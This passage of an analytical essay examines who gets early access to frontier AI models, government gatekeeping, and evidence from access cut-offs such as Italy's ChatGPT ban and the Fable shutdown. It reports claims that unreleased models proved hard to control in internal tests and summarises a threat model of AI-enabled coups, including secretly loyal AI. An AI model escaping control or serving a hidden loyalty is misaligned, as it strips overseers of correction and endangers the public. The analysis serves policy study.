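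Officials can also have personal connections to AI companies. One of the Pentagon's new AI partners, Reflection AI, is backed by 1789 Capital, a venture firm in which the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner and investor, according to PYMNTS. An administration deciding on early access could therefore be deciding about a competitor of a company in which the president's family has a stake, though this doesn't show that Reflection AI got special treatment.

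Companies still lobby when the government helps choose the users. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. A rural hospital almost certainly can't reach a cabinet secretary the way some companies can.

The great advantage of a government gatekeeper is, in principle, court review, because judges can overturn official decisions but rarely make a company take a customer. How much this helps an excluded firm depends on how the government acts. When the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a risk, the company could sue, although an appeals court ruled on April 8 that the label could stand while the case continued, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies*. A firm missing from OpenAI's list in June would have had a harder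 time suing. OpenAI could say it was following a government request, while the government could say OpenAI had chosen voluntarily, so the firm would first have had to prove that there was an official decision to challenge.

### The case for government selection

The government can know things about an applicant that a developer can't find out. An identity check might confirm that a company exists and has a good security team, while an intelligence agency knows that a foreign spy service has an agent on that team. The agency could warn the developer and still let it choose the users, but the developer might ignore a warning about a big customer, and intelligence agencies often can't reveal enough to convince it. This supports letting the government veto particular applicants for security reasons, but it is a much weaker argument for letting officials choose the whole list.

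Government selection also answers the objection that a private company decided whose systems to defend first. Officials are at least supposed to act for the public, and they can give priority to organizations with little commercial value. IFP, a think tank that wants the government better prepared for AI advances, notes that CISA, the US cyber defense agency, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. A government with a say in the first partner list would probably have included its own agency.

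The weakness of this argument is that the public had little say. Congress has not passed a law giving the White House the power to choose a model's users, and voters can't judge a list they haven't seen. Officials may also define the public narrowly. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models, even though attackers can reach American companies through flaws in European software.

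Supporters also see the government as a check on private firms. It could notice that a developer was admitting its best customers and leaving out their competitors. A second review is better at preventing wrongful admissions than wrongful refusals, because an applicant now needs two approvals. If the developer and the government would each approve 80 of 100 applicants, and their judgments are unrelated, only about 64 get in. The government could help excluded applicants only if it could add names as well as remove them. The order's wording on joint selection allows this, but nobody outside the process knows whether it has happened.

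### The case against it

The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened, and the think tank accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. But because the lists are secret, the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

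Companies can play favorites too, as the lobbying over Glasswing suggested, but a firm that Anthropic turned down could try OpenAI. Applicants lose that modest protection if the same officials approve both companies' lists, because one refusal can then shut a firm out of both models.

Some secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the agency most. Thieves could use a list of partners to choose which accounts to steal. These reasons don't apply to the general criteria for becoming a partner, the length of the review or the procedure for contesting a refusal. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the whole framework private "baffling". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier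 AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A company that has read the rules can set up the required storage and logs in advance and plan its launch around the review, while one that hasn't might learn of them a month before its planned release. This advantage is probably small for now, because few companies build models strong enough to qualify, and Axios' sources expected many developers of weaker systems to fall outside the framework. It would grow if smaller companies caught up, or if buyers began to treat a government review as a mark of quality.

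David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a different objection, that restricting American models will help China win the AI race. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes this as part of a public split among the president's supporters in technology. When Kimi K3 came out in July and matched or beat Fable and GPT‑5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, Sacks wrote that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". US and British testers placed Kimi K3 well behind the newest closed models at hacking, so the closed models still led in the area that worried the government most. A 13-day delay hardly affects that lead. But if the best open-weight models are about half a year behind, a full 30-day review of every new model would use up about a sixth of the lead before the trusted partners had started.

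## How could privileged access turn into lasting power?

Early access to a model gives someone lasting power only if they gain something from it that they keep after everyone else has the same model. Early users could gain customers, knowledge of other people's weaknesses, faster research, influence over rules, or control over people who depend on them, though any of these advantages can fade.

### Five ways to keep an advantage

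A company that gets a strong model early can sell better products than its competitors and spend the profits on computing power or on access to the next model. How long this advantage lasts depends largely on how easily customers can leave. Suppose a security vendor wins 200 customers while its rivals wait for access. If 5% of those customers leave each month after the rivals catch up, about 108 remain after a year. If only 1% leave each month, about 177 remain, and the vendor has more money than its rivals when the next model arrives. The advantage fades fastest if rivals get the model before customers sign long contracts, or if several companies have it and compete by cutting prices.

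Early users can also learn about weaknesses in other organizations' software. *Cut Off*, an essay Leicht wrote soon after Glasswing began, suggests that a spy agency would want early access to a model like Mythos Preview because it may already be using secret flaws to break into foreign systems. The agency would want to know which of those flaws the model can find before anyone patches them. Knowledge of a flaw loses most of its value once the owner fixes it. It also loses value when someone else finds the flaw, and Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model in April. But an intruder who steals passwords or product plans before the patch still has them afterward.

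Faster AI research is the advantage most likely to grow, because a developer can use each model to build the next one sooner. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves itself.

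*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

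Suppose two developers start at the same point, and AI lets one progress at twice the old pace and the other at 1.5 times. After a year, the faster one leads by six months of progress at the old pace, and its rival would need four months to cover that distance. The gap stops growing if the rival gets equally good tools, or if the leader runs short of chips or ideas. Distillation also helps followers. Anthropic objects to it, but critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) consider it a standard part of AI development.

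Outsiders can't easily judge how soon the acceleration at Anthropic might slow down. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Lawmakers who want to regulate AI research need to know how fast it is moving, and the companies they would regulate have the best evidence. Controlling that evidence can give the companies influence over the rules. A leading company can also recommend standards that it already meets and its competitors don't. Its influence could outlast its technical lead, since a licensing rule stays in force until somebody changes it. Lawmakers can limit this influence by hiring experts who have access to the same evidence, or by writing rules that expire unless renewed.

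Companies become dependent on a model when they build their products around it, as customers of Fable 5 found when the model went offline in June. Organizations that test AI can become dependent too. In a discussion of the essay *Model access for third-parties*, safety researchers debated whether testers should keep quiet about any special access they have. One argued that they should, because other groups would otherwise pester the developers, and testers relied entirely on the developers' goodwill. Others thought it was harmful for testers to avoid complaining about access. Users become less dependent when they can switch to a similar model from another company or download one. Testers also need a right to access that doesn't depend on pleasing the developer.

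### Models that only employees can use

A developer's employees usually get a model before anyone else, and some can use it with few safeguards. They can also use models that the company never sells. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed one called Model 2. Its staff used the model heavily for coding, multi-step tasks and generating data, but the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 was a smaller improvement than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

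By November the gap between internal and public models seems to have been much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had far more powerful models than they sold. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

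Mills' sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

Keeping a model internal would make it much harder for criminals to use, since they would have to steal the weights or get help from an insider. But it would not protect anyone from the model itself or from the people who run it. The Hugging Face breach involved unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

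Companies could instead sell products built on a model without selling open-ended access to it. Mills describes this option for business, science and mathematics. A hospital might get a tool for analyzing scans, but its staff couldn't ask the underlying model questions. This would spread some of the benefits, but the developer would decide which problems its best AI worked on.

AI companies may need revenue too much to keep their strongest models internal for long. One reader of *Model access for third-parties* doubted that they could keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. Its author replied that they might raise money through private demonstrations to investors, government funding or other businesses. In June the author thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that nearly anyone could buy. Since then, the companies have kept releasing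 new models to the public.

Even if customers got a new model on the same day as employees, employees could still do more with it. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Someone with that much computing power can run thousands of copies of a model on a problem when a customer can afford to run only one.

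### What is a three-month lag worth?

METR's measurements give a rough idea of how far ahead an early user is. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

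If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a lag of *L* months makes the early user's horizon 2^(*L*/3.6) times as long as everyone else's. For a three-month lag, the ratio is 2^0.83, or about 1.8. The table compares this with a doubling time of seven months, close to METR's earlier long-run estimate.

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months | Early user's horizon if others have 27 hours, at the faster pace |
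|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 86 hours |

As AI progress speeds up, a government review or partner program of fixed length puts outsiders further behind, even if nobody tightens the rules. At the slower pace, outsiders fell behind by a factor of 1.8 in six months, and now they fall that far behind in three.

The ratios are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A change of that size would put the ratio between 1.7 and 1.9 for a three-month lag, and between 2.9 and 3.6 for a six-month lag. The horizons, measured in hours, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

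But a horizon 1.8 times as long doesn't make a model 1.8 times as useful. METR (2026) explained that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work people can automate, because a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, which take people longer to fix. A 50% success rate is also too low for some jobs. Equal ratios don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026) found that models could progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

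The measure is also based mostly on software tasks, for which a computer can often check the answer. Models do worse when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Real work is also messier than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had seen in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A lead in programming may therefore be little help to someone who wants to win an election or negotiate a treaty.

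On the other hand, the calculation could underestimate the future value of a lead, because it assumes steady doubling. *Model access for third-parties* uses a forecast in which the newest internal model makes software research 84 times faster in February 2029, while outsiders with a model three months older work only 9 times faster. These numbers are speculative, and the author expects them to overstate the gap because outsiders will do other kinds of work, where AI helps less.

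### The argument about coups

The most extreme form of lasting power would be control of a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the observation that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could do these people's jobs without refusing. The authors worry about AI that is openly or secretly loyal to one leader, but also about a few people having exclusive access to the strongest AI. Their argument about exclusive access goes roughly like this:

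1. AI will surpass the best human experts in abilities that help people seize power, mainly weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Whoever controls it could run millions of copies.
2. If everybody had this AI, different groups could keep each other in check.
3. Fewer organizations will have it, because training costs will rise, the first developer to automate AI research may pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security reasons.
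4. Fewer people within those organizations will have it. Companies will restrict dangerous abilities, but executives and heads of state may demand access for themselves. Once AI does the research, most human researchers will no longer need access.
5. A very small group could therefore become much more capable than everyone who might stop it.

A group with privileged access could use AI to design and build weapons without employees who might alert the authorities. It could hack military robots that a state had already deployed, or find legal loopholes and political strategies for gradually removing limits on a leader's power. It wouldn't need to defeat a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

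According to the paper, the first premise requires AI far beyond the systems of 2025. Mythos Preview came closest in hacking, but the British government's tests of whole attacks used networks that nobody was defending. Support for the third premise is mixed. Training is expensive, but open-weight models have stayed about half a year behind the frontier, which gives many groups a substitute. That gap could matter much more if AI research keeps accelerating. Mills' reporting supports the fourth premise more directly, although a model that many employees use is far from being one executive's exclusive property.

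For now, a company with the best model is vulnerable to its government, as Anthropic found in June. The export-control order makes it hard to imagine an AI company overthrowing the US government soon, but it also shows how officials might take control of a company's models for themselves.

The paper's main remedy for exclusive access is to share AI among several independent groups, with different rules for different abilities. Ideally, the public should have access to general reasoning and strategy abilities. If that is too risky, access should go to many people inside the company, along with its auditors, oversight bodies, and both the executive and legislative branches of government. Developing AI-enabled weapons should require substantial government oversight. Militaries should use AI from several developers, so that one company can't build a secret loyalty into all their systems.

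The authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They still expect the protections to help, because many potential plotters might try to seize power only if an easy opportunity arose.

### Does Glasswing fit the pattern?

In 2026, commentators disagreed about whether Project Glasswing was an example of this danger or a protection against it. Critics thought it was dangerous, even if everyone involved meant well, for a private company to give a small coalition exclusive access to a powerful hacking tool with no outside rules for choosing the members. Others pointed out that the members were repairing systems that a small group might otherwise attack during a political crisis.

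The coup report supports parts of both arguments. It lists hacking among the abilities that could help someone seize power, but it recommends using hacking AI to secure AI companies, governments and essential infrastructure before that AI is widely released, with several people closely monitoring its use. Glasswing followed the advice about early defensive use fairly closely, but its oversight was weaker because Anthropic chose the partners and set the terms itself.

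The partners were unlikely to conspire, because they included competitors, such as Google and Microsoft, and could use the model only through an API. Anthropic's position was closer to what the authors fear, because its employees had the model first and it could cut off any partner. The partner list therefore matters less to this argument than who could check what happened inside Anthropic.

### Scarce chips and middle powers

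Leicht argues that access to frontier AI will narrow even if nobody intends to concentrate power. Developers will withhold dangerous models and check customers more strictly, partly to prevent distillation, because a company can't easily recover its research costs if a rival copies its model within six months. The US government will then want a say in who gets access, and may use it to win concessions in unrelated negotiations, such as those over trade.

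Because computing power is limited, a country can't rely on the size of its market to secure access. A traditional software company can sell one more copy of a program at almost no cost, so it has good reason to serve every country. An AI company needs scarce chips to answer each request, so a new customer may take capacity from an existing one. Leicht doesn't expect greater efficiency to solve the problem, because it makes last year's model cheaper, while competitors may need the newest one.

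Leicht is most worried about middle powers, countries that have no frontier developer and often plan to rely on models that are good enough. Leicht forecasts that US security agencies will get each new model first, followed by trusted defenders (mostly American firms) and then customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else will use it through limited products such as chatbots. By the time they get full access, the next model will already have started through the same stages.

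Some of this has happened. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited five months for Mythos, and in July the Trump administration was reportedly blocking allies from using the strongest models. But people in many countries can now use Fable 5.2 and GPT‑6.2 Astra, and Anthropic charges about a third as much for Mythos as it did in April. The lower price is hard to reconcile with a worsening chip shortage, although a task's cost also depends on how much text the model produces.

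Leicht wants governments to build more data centers and strengthen defenses against hacking and biological attacks, which would reduce the need for restrictions. Allies could also offer American cloud companies cheap energy in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A company that broke the agreement would lose the power supply to its data center, so the companies would have a financial reason to object if Washington tried to restrict access. The agreement would help against a developer that preferred richer customers, but it could not have kept Fable online in June, when Anthropic faced criminal penalties for exporting it.

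### The case for fewer users

Wide access gives power to aggressors as well as to people who might resist them. Suppose one user in 10,000 would use a dangerous model for a serious attack. With 200 users, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2%. With a million users, about 100 would. A program like Glasswing carries more risk than the 200-user example because each member organization may give many employees access, but the risk is still much lower than with a million users.

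A small group of users is also easier to audit. The coup report warns that a single request may not reveal a plot, since early steps can look like ordinary lobbying or security work. It recommends that reviewers look for patterns over many sessions and consider each user's role. An independent team could do this for 200 known organizations. It would learn much less from a million accounts if it didn't know the owners' jobs and employers, and nothing about someone running an open-weight model at home.

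Whether wide access limits power or mainly increases danger depends on the ability being shared. If one political party uses AI to write persuasive messages, its opponents can answer with the same tool. Giving everyone a model that can design a dangerous virus would not protect anyone from the virus. Hacking falls in between, since a defender with the same model can find and fix a flaw but may be too slow. These differences support the coup report's advice to share strategic abilities more widely than the ability to develop weapons.

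Accountability also depends on what auditors are allowed to see and publish. At Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the company had made redactions, but readers could not check most of the strongest evidence. Audits also mainly catch people who break the rules, and an early user can win customers, speed up its research and advise lawmakers while following them.

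## What has happened when some people had access and others did not?

People who get a model early may be richer, more skilled or keener on new tools than people who don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups can't isolate the model's effect. Sudden losses of access give better evidence. When a regulator or a server failure cuts off one group, researchers can compare the change in that group's work with the change among similar people who kept access. If output falls by 5% in the first group and rises by 2% in the second, the estimated effect of losing access is a fall of 7 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which nobody can check directly.

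### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law. OpenAI cut off Italian users the same day and restored their access on April 28. The ban is useful for studying the effects of access because it surprised nearly everyone and was unrelated to how Italian firms were doing. But the ChatGPT of that spring was weak by today's standards. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) cites a test in which it gave wrong answers to 52% of 517 programming questions.

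Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, for four working days before the ban and four after it. They compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain. On an average day about 23% of the users did some productive work on the site, and the ban did not significantly change that. But it lowered the share who closed an issue (a reported bug or a request) by 0.45 percentage points, about a third of the usual 1.4%.

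Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Beginners may have been losing time on answers they couldn't recognize as wrong, or the chatbot may have distracted them. The data can't settle this because they don't show who had been using it.

The study's main weakness is that programmers lost access only briefly and partially. They could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, and many Italians seem to have got around the ban with tools that hide a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured experience by the age of a programmer's GitHub account, which is only a rough measure of skill.

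Estimates of the ban's effect vary widely. An earlier version of the same research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used hourly data on about 8,000 users and reported in April 2023 that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. The drop in overall output disappeared in the later version, which used a larger sample and different measures. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. Large effects estimated from a few days of data are therefore uncertain, even when they come from a good natural experiment.

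*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) looked at share prices instead. It sorted companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could help with, and matched the Italian ones with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The more exposed Italian companies did around 9% worse over the four weeks of the ban. Small and new companies lost the most, while the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. The paper suggests that large companies may have gained slightly because the ban held back smaller rivals, in which case a ban that applies to everyone can still favor incumbents.

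Share prices, though, reflect investors' expectations rather than companies' output. The exposed companies' shares had not clearly recovered two months after ChatGPT came back, which is odd if losing the tool caused the fall. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of more regulation, as Bertomeu and colleagues suggest.

Their comparison of financial analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who cover the same Italian company is more convincing, because news about the company affects both groups. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban and that forecasts became less accurate. The effect was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, as one would expect if losing the tool was the cause.

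### Traders during ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT outages cut off all users at once without a regulator's involvement, and they happen often enough for researchers to study many cases. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in American shares declined during outages. The decline was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when traders would most want help interpreting it.

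The outage study and the Italian study disagree about the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share, which widened in Italy during the ban but narrowed during outages. Both results could be right, because dealers widen the gap when they fear trading with somebody who knows more than they do. An outage may briefly remove some well-informed traders, whereas a four-week ban makes research harder for local investors and leaves foreign ones unaffected. Still, because two similar shocks moved the gap in opposite directions, it is risky to use either to predict what would happen if a company withheld a much stronger model.

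Outages can also coincide with heavy demand, and a busy news day changes trading even without an outage. Comparing companies with and without fresh news reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes something closer to privileged access. Short sellers, who bet that a share will fall, were already trading in line with AI readings of market sentiment before ChatGPT existed, and may have used machine learning as early as 2010. Small private investors started to trade in the same way almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and the pattern faded during outages. So professionals seem to have had a head start of up to twelve years, which a cheap public product then reduced. AI use is inferred from trading patterns, which don't show how much of the professionals' wealth came from the head start.

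Giving everyone the same model also has drawbacks. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* argues that when many small investors consult the same chatbot, their separate mistakes become a shared one that affects the whole market.

### What customers lost when Fable went offline

The June 2026 export-control order created a similar experiment with a far stronger model, because Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 before customers could prepare.

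Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable during the three days before the shutdown and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Hua counted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and checked whether each one was merged into the project within seven days.

Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests that were merged by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may have been zero. Fable users also did not slow down during the shutdown. They opened 5.0 pull requests a day, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release and 5.2 after the shutdown ended. Opus 4.8 scored about 11 points lower than Fable on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of programming skill, but these programmers apparently got about as much done with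 it.

Before Fable came out, the people who went on to use it were already merging about 93% of their requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only about 7 points. An effect at the top of Hua's range would have more than halved the share of requests that weren't merged within a week. Programmers also merged their own requests in 95% of a sample of 2,019, mostly without anyone else's approval. A merge therefore shows that a programmer was satisfied with the work, but not that it was difficult or good. If Fable let people attempt harder projects, the merge rate probably wouldn't reflect that.

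The group switched quickly. Fable's share of its pull requests fell from 82% to under 1%, while Opus 4.8's reached just under 75%. In the first two weeks after Fable returned, its share recovered to only 27%. The shutdown may have broken a habit, but novelty probably explains part of the difference, since many people try a new model in its first three days and then go back to a cheaper one. Hua identified models from a label that Anthropic's coding tool adds, so these shares don't show how much work moved to other companies' models.

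Other companies tried to attract Fable's users. On June 14, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, was promoting a combination of several models as a substitute for Fable (高, 2026, *Fable 5 刚被封杀，OpenRouter 用「多模型协作」搞出了「平替天团」*).

Spending data show no obvious damage to Anthropic as a whole. The payments company Ramp tracks the bills of more than 70,000 American businesses. In May, 41% of them paid Anthropic and 39% paid OpenAI, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). In July, Anthropic's share was 43.5%, up 1.1 points from June, and OpenAI's was 39.7%, according to 方's *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (2026). Anthropic's share therefore rose in both the month of the shutdown and the month after it. Anthropic's annualized revenue also rose, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times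 figures cited in Willison's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026).

Fable itself sold less well. Accounts of the Ramp data put it at 8% or 11.4% of July spending, perhaps because they use different totals, and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol earned clearly more. The order does not explain all of this. Sol cost less and reached the public eight days after Fable came back, and Anthropic changed Fable's price several times in July, as IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) notes. Ramp's customers are also smaller than the average American business. A company that paid for Opus throughout June counts as an Anthropic customer in these figures even if losing Fable ruined one of its products.

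The order may have hurt Anthropic most by reducing future buyers' trust, a loss that wouldn't appear in monthly bills. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that government actions could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast.

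### When a supplier cuts off a competitor

A developer can also withdraw access for its own reasons. In June 2025 the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, said Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Two months later Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude and accused OpenAI's staff of breaking the terms of service, but would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

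The two cases suggest that a firm building on one supplier's model can lose an important part of its product when that supplier starts to see it as a rival. Windsurf's users had chosen the tool partly for Claude, so Windsurf had to buy capacity through other companies and promote a Google model instead. OpenAI was less vulnerable because it had its own models, and it launched GPT‑5 within a week of the report.

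Neither case gives a usable estimate of the damage. Within about six weeks of Windsurf's announcement, OpenAI's purchase had collapsed, Google had hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another AI company had bought what remained and regained access to Claude, so nobody could isolate the effect of losing Claude. Windsurf's experience also may not apply to an ordinary customer, because Anthropic chose whom to cut off, whereas an outage hits customers regardless of how threatening they are.

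### Did Glasswing's partners pull ahead?

Mosk found that partner firms with access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. This comparison measured security work. It doesn't show whether the partners took customers from excluded rivals, which would be much harder to establish.

The obvious method is an event study, which would check whether partners' shares rose more than their rivals' when Anthropic published its list of partners on April 7, 2026. For example, it could compare CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were on the list, with Zscaler and SentinelOne, which were not. But Anthropic named only eleven outside partners and left more than 40 others with access unnamed, so a company missing from the list might also have had the model. Investors also learned from the announcement that AI had become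 much better at hacking, which could raise or lower the value of any security company. For partners such as Apple and Microsoft, early use of a bug-finding tool would explain very little of any change in share price.

Sales data would be better, especially data on contracts that a partner and an excluded rival both bid for. A study would also need to account for Anthropic having chosen partners that were already large and important. If the partners grew faster than smaller rivals in 2026, they might have done so without Mythos.

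### Switching to models that nobody can withdraw

Customers who lose access, or fear losing it, can look for a substitute. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The companies' reported reasons concern price and quality more than access, so the report is evidence that substitutes are good enough to use, but not that American restrictions drove companies to them.

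Foreign buyers have another reason to switch. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the June order restricted a running service. A foreign bank that had built on Fable therefore had no copy to fall back on. Next time, it might reasonably accept a somewhat weaker model if it can keep a copy. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus warns of a version of this danger, in which tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster. It also warns that China might restrict American models in return. Complaints and warnings are much easier to find than figures on what foreign customers bought after June.

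A gatekeeper can demand less from users who have good alternatives. Suppose a software firm would earn $1 million more a year with a restricted model than with the best open one. It should be willing to sacrifice at most that much to keep its access, whether by paying fees, handing over data or following the gatekeeper's rules. If a new open model cuts the difference to $200,000, the gatekeeper can demand at most a fifth as much from that firm.

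The same open model may also help an attacker whom the gatekeeper had kept out. But open models may catch up faster at some tasks than at others. If one becomes good enough for ordinary programming but stays behind at hacking, the gatekeeper loses commercial power and the restriction still prevents some attacks. It would be worse if an open model were good at writing exploits but too unreliable for a bank to use, because criminals would have a substitute while honest customers still needed the gatekeeper's permission. The best open models are about half a year behind at hacking, so a restriction that lasts much longer than that risks leading to this worse outcome.

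Switching models doesn't always weaken the gatekeeper, either. Most of the programmers in Hua's study moved to another Anthropic model. A company that adopts a Chinese model no longer needs permission from Anthropic or Washington, but it may come to rely on a Chinese developer for the next version.

### Vetted laboratories and dangerous pathogens

The United States has restricted access to dangerous germs for much longer than to AI models. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a false laboratory letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a private collection. No law prevented anyone from having them. The government responded with a list of "select agents" that only registered laboratories could send or receive (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security*). After the anthrax letters of 2001, new laws required every laboratory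 that held these agents to register and the government to check each person who worked with them. By the end of 2012 the program covered over 400 facilities and more than 13,000 people.

In 2010 Dias and colleagues tested whether the tighter rules had harmed research. They counted papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, for comparison. The number of papers on the restricted germs rose, because funding had soared, but each paper cost much more. Morse gives the averages:

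| Subject | Under the rules? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

If the cost of research on anthrax and Ebola would otherwise have risen by the same proportion as the cost of research on *Klebsiella*, something else multiplied it by about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. The rules are one possible cause. A virologist at an Army laboratory told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that clearance to enter the most secure rooms took about a month in 1998, and that new staff later waited six to nine months to enter even the level below. Morse gives other possible causes, including more animal experiments in expensive secure laboratories and universities charging more of their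 scientists' salaries to grants. A large, sudden increase in funding may also have paid for buildings and equipment before it produced many papers.

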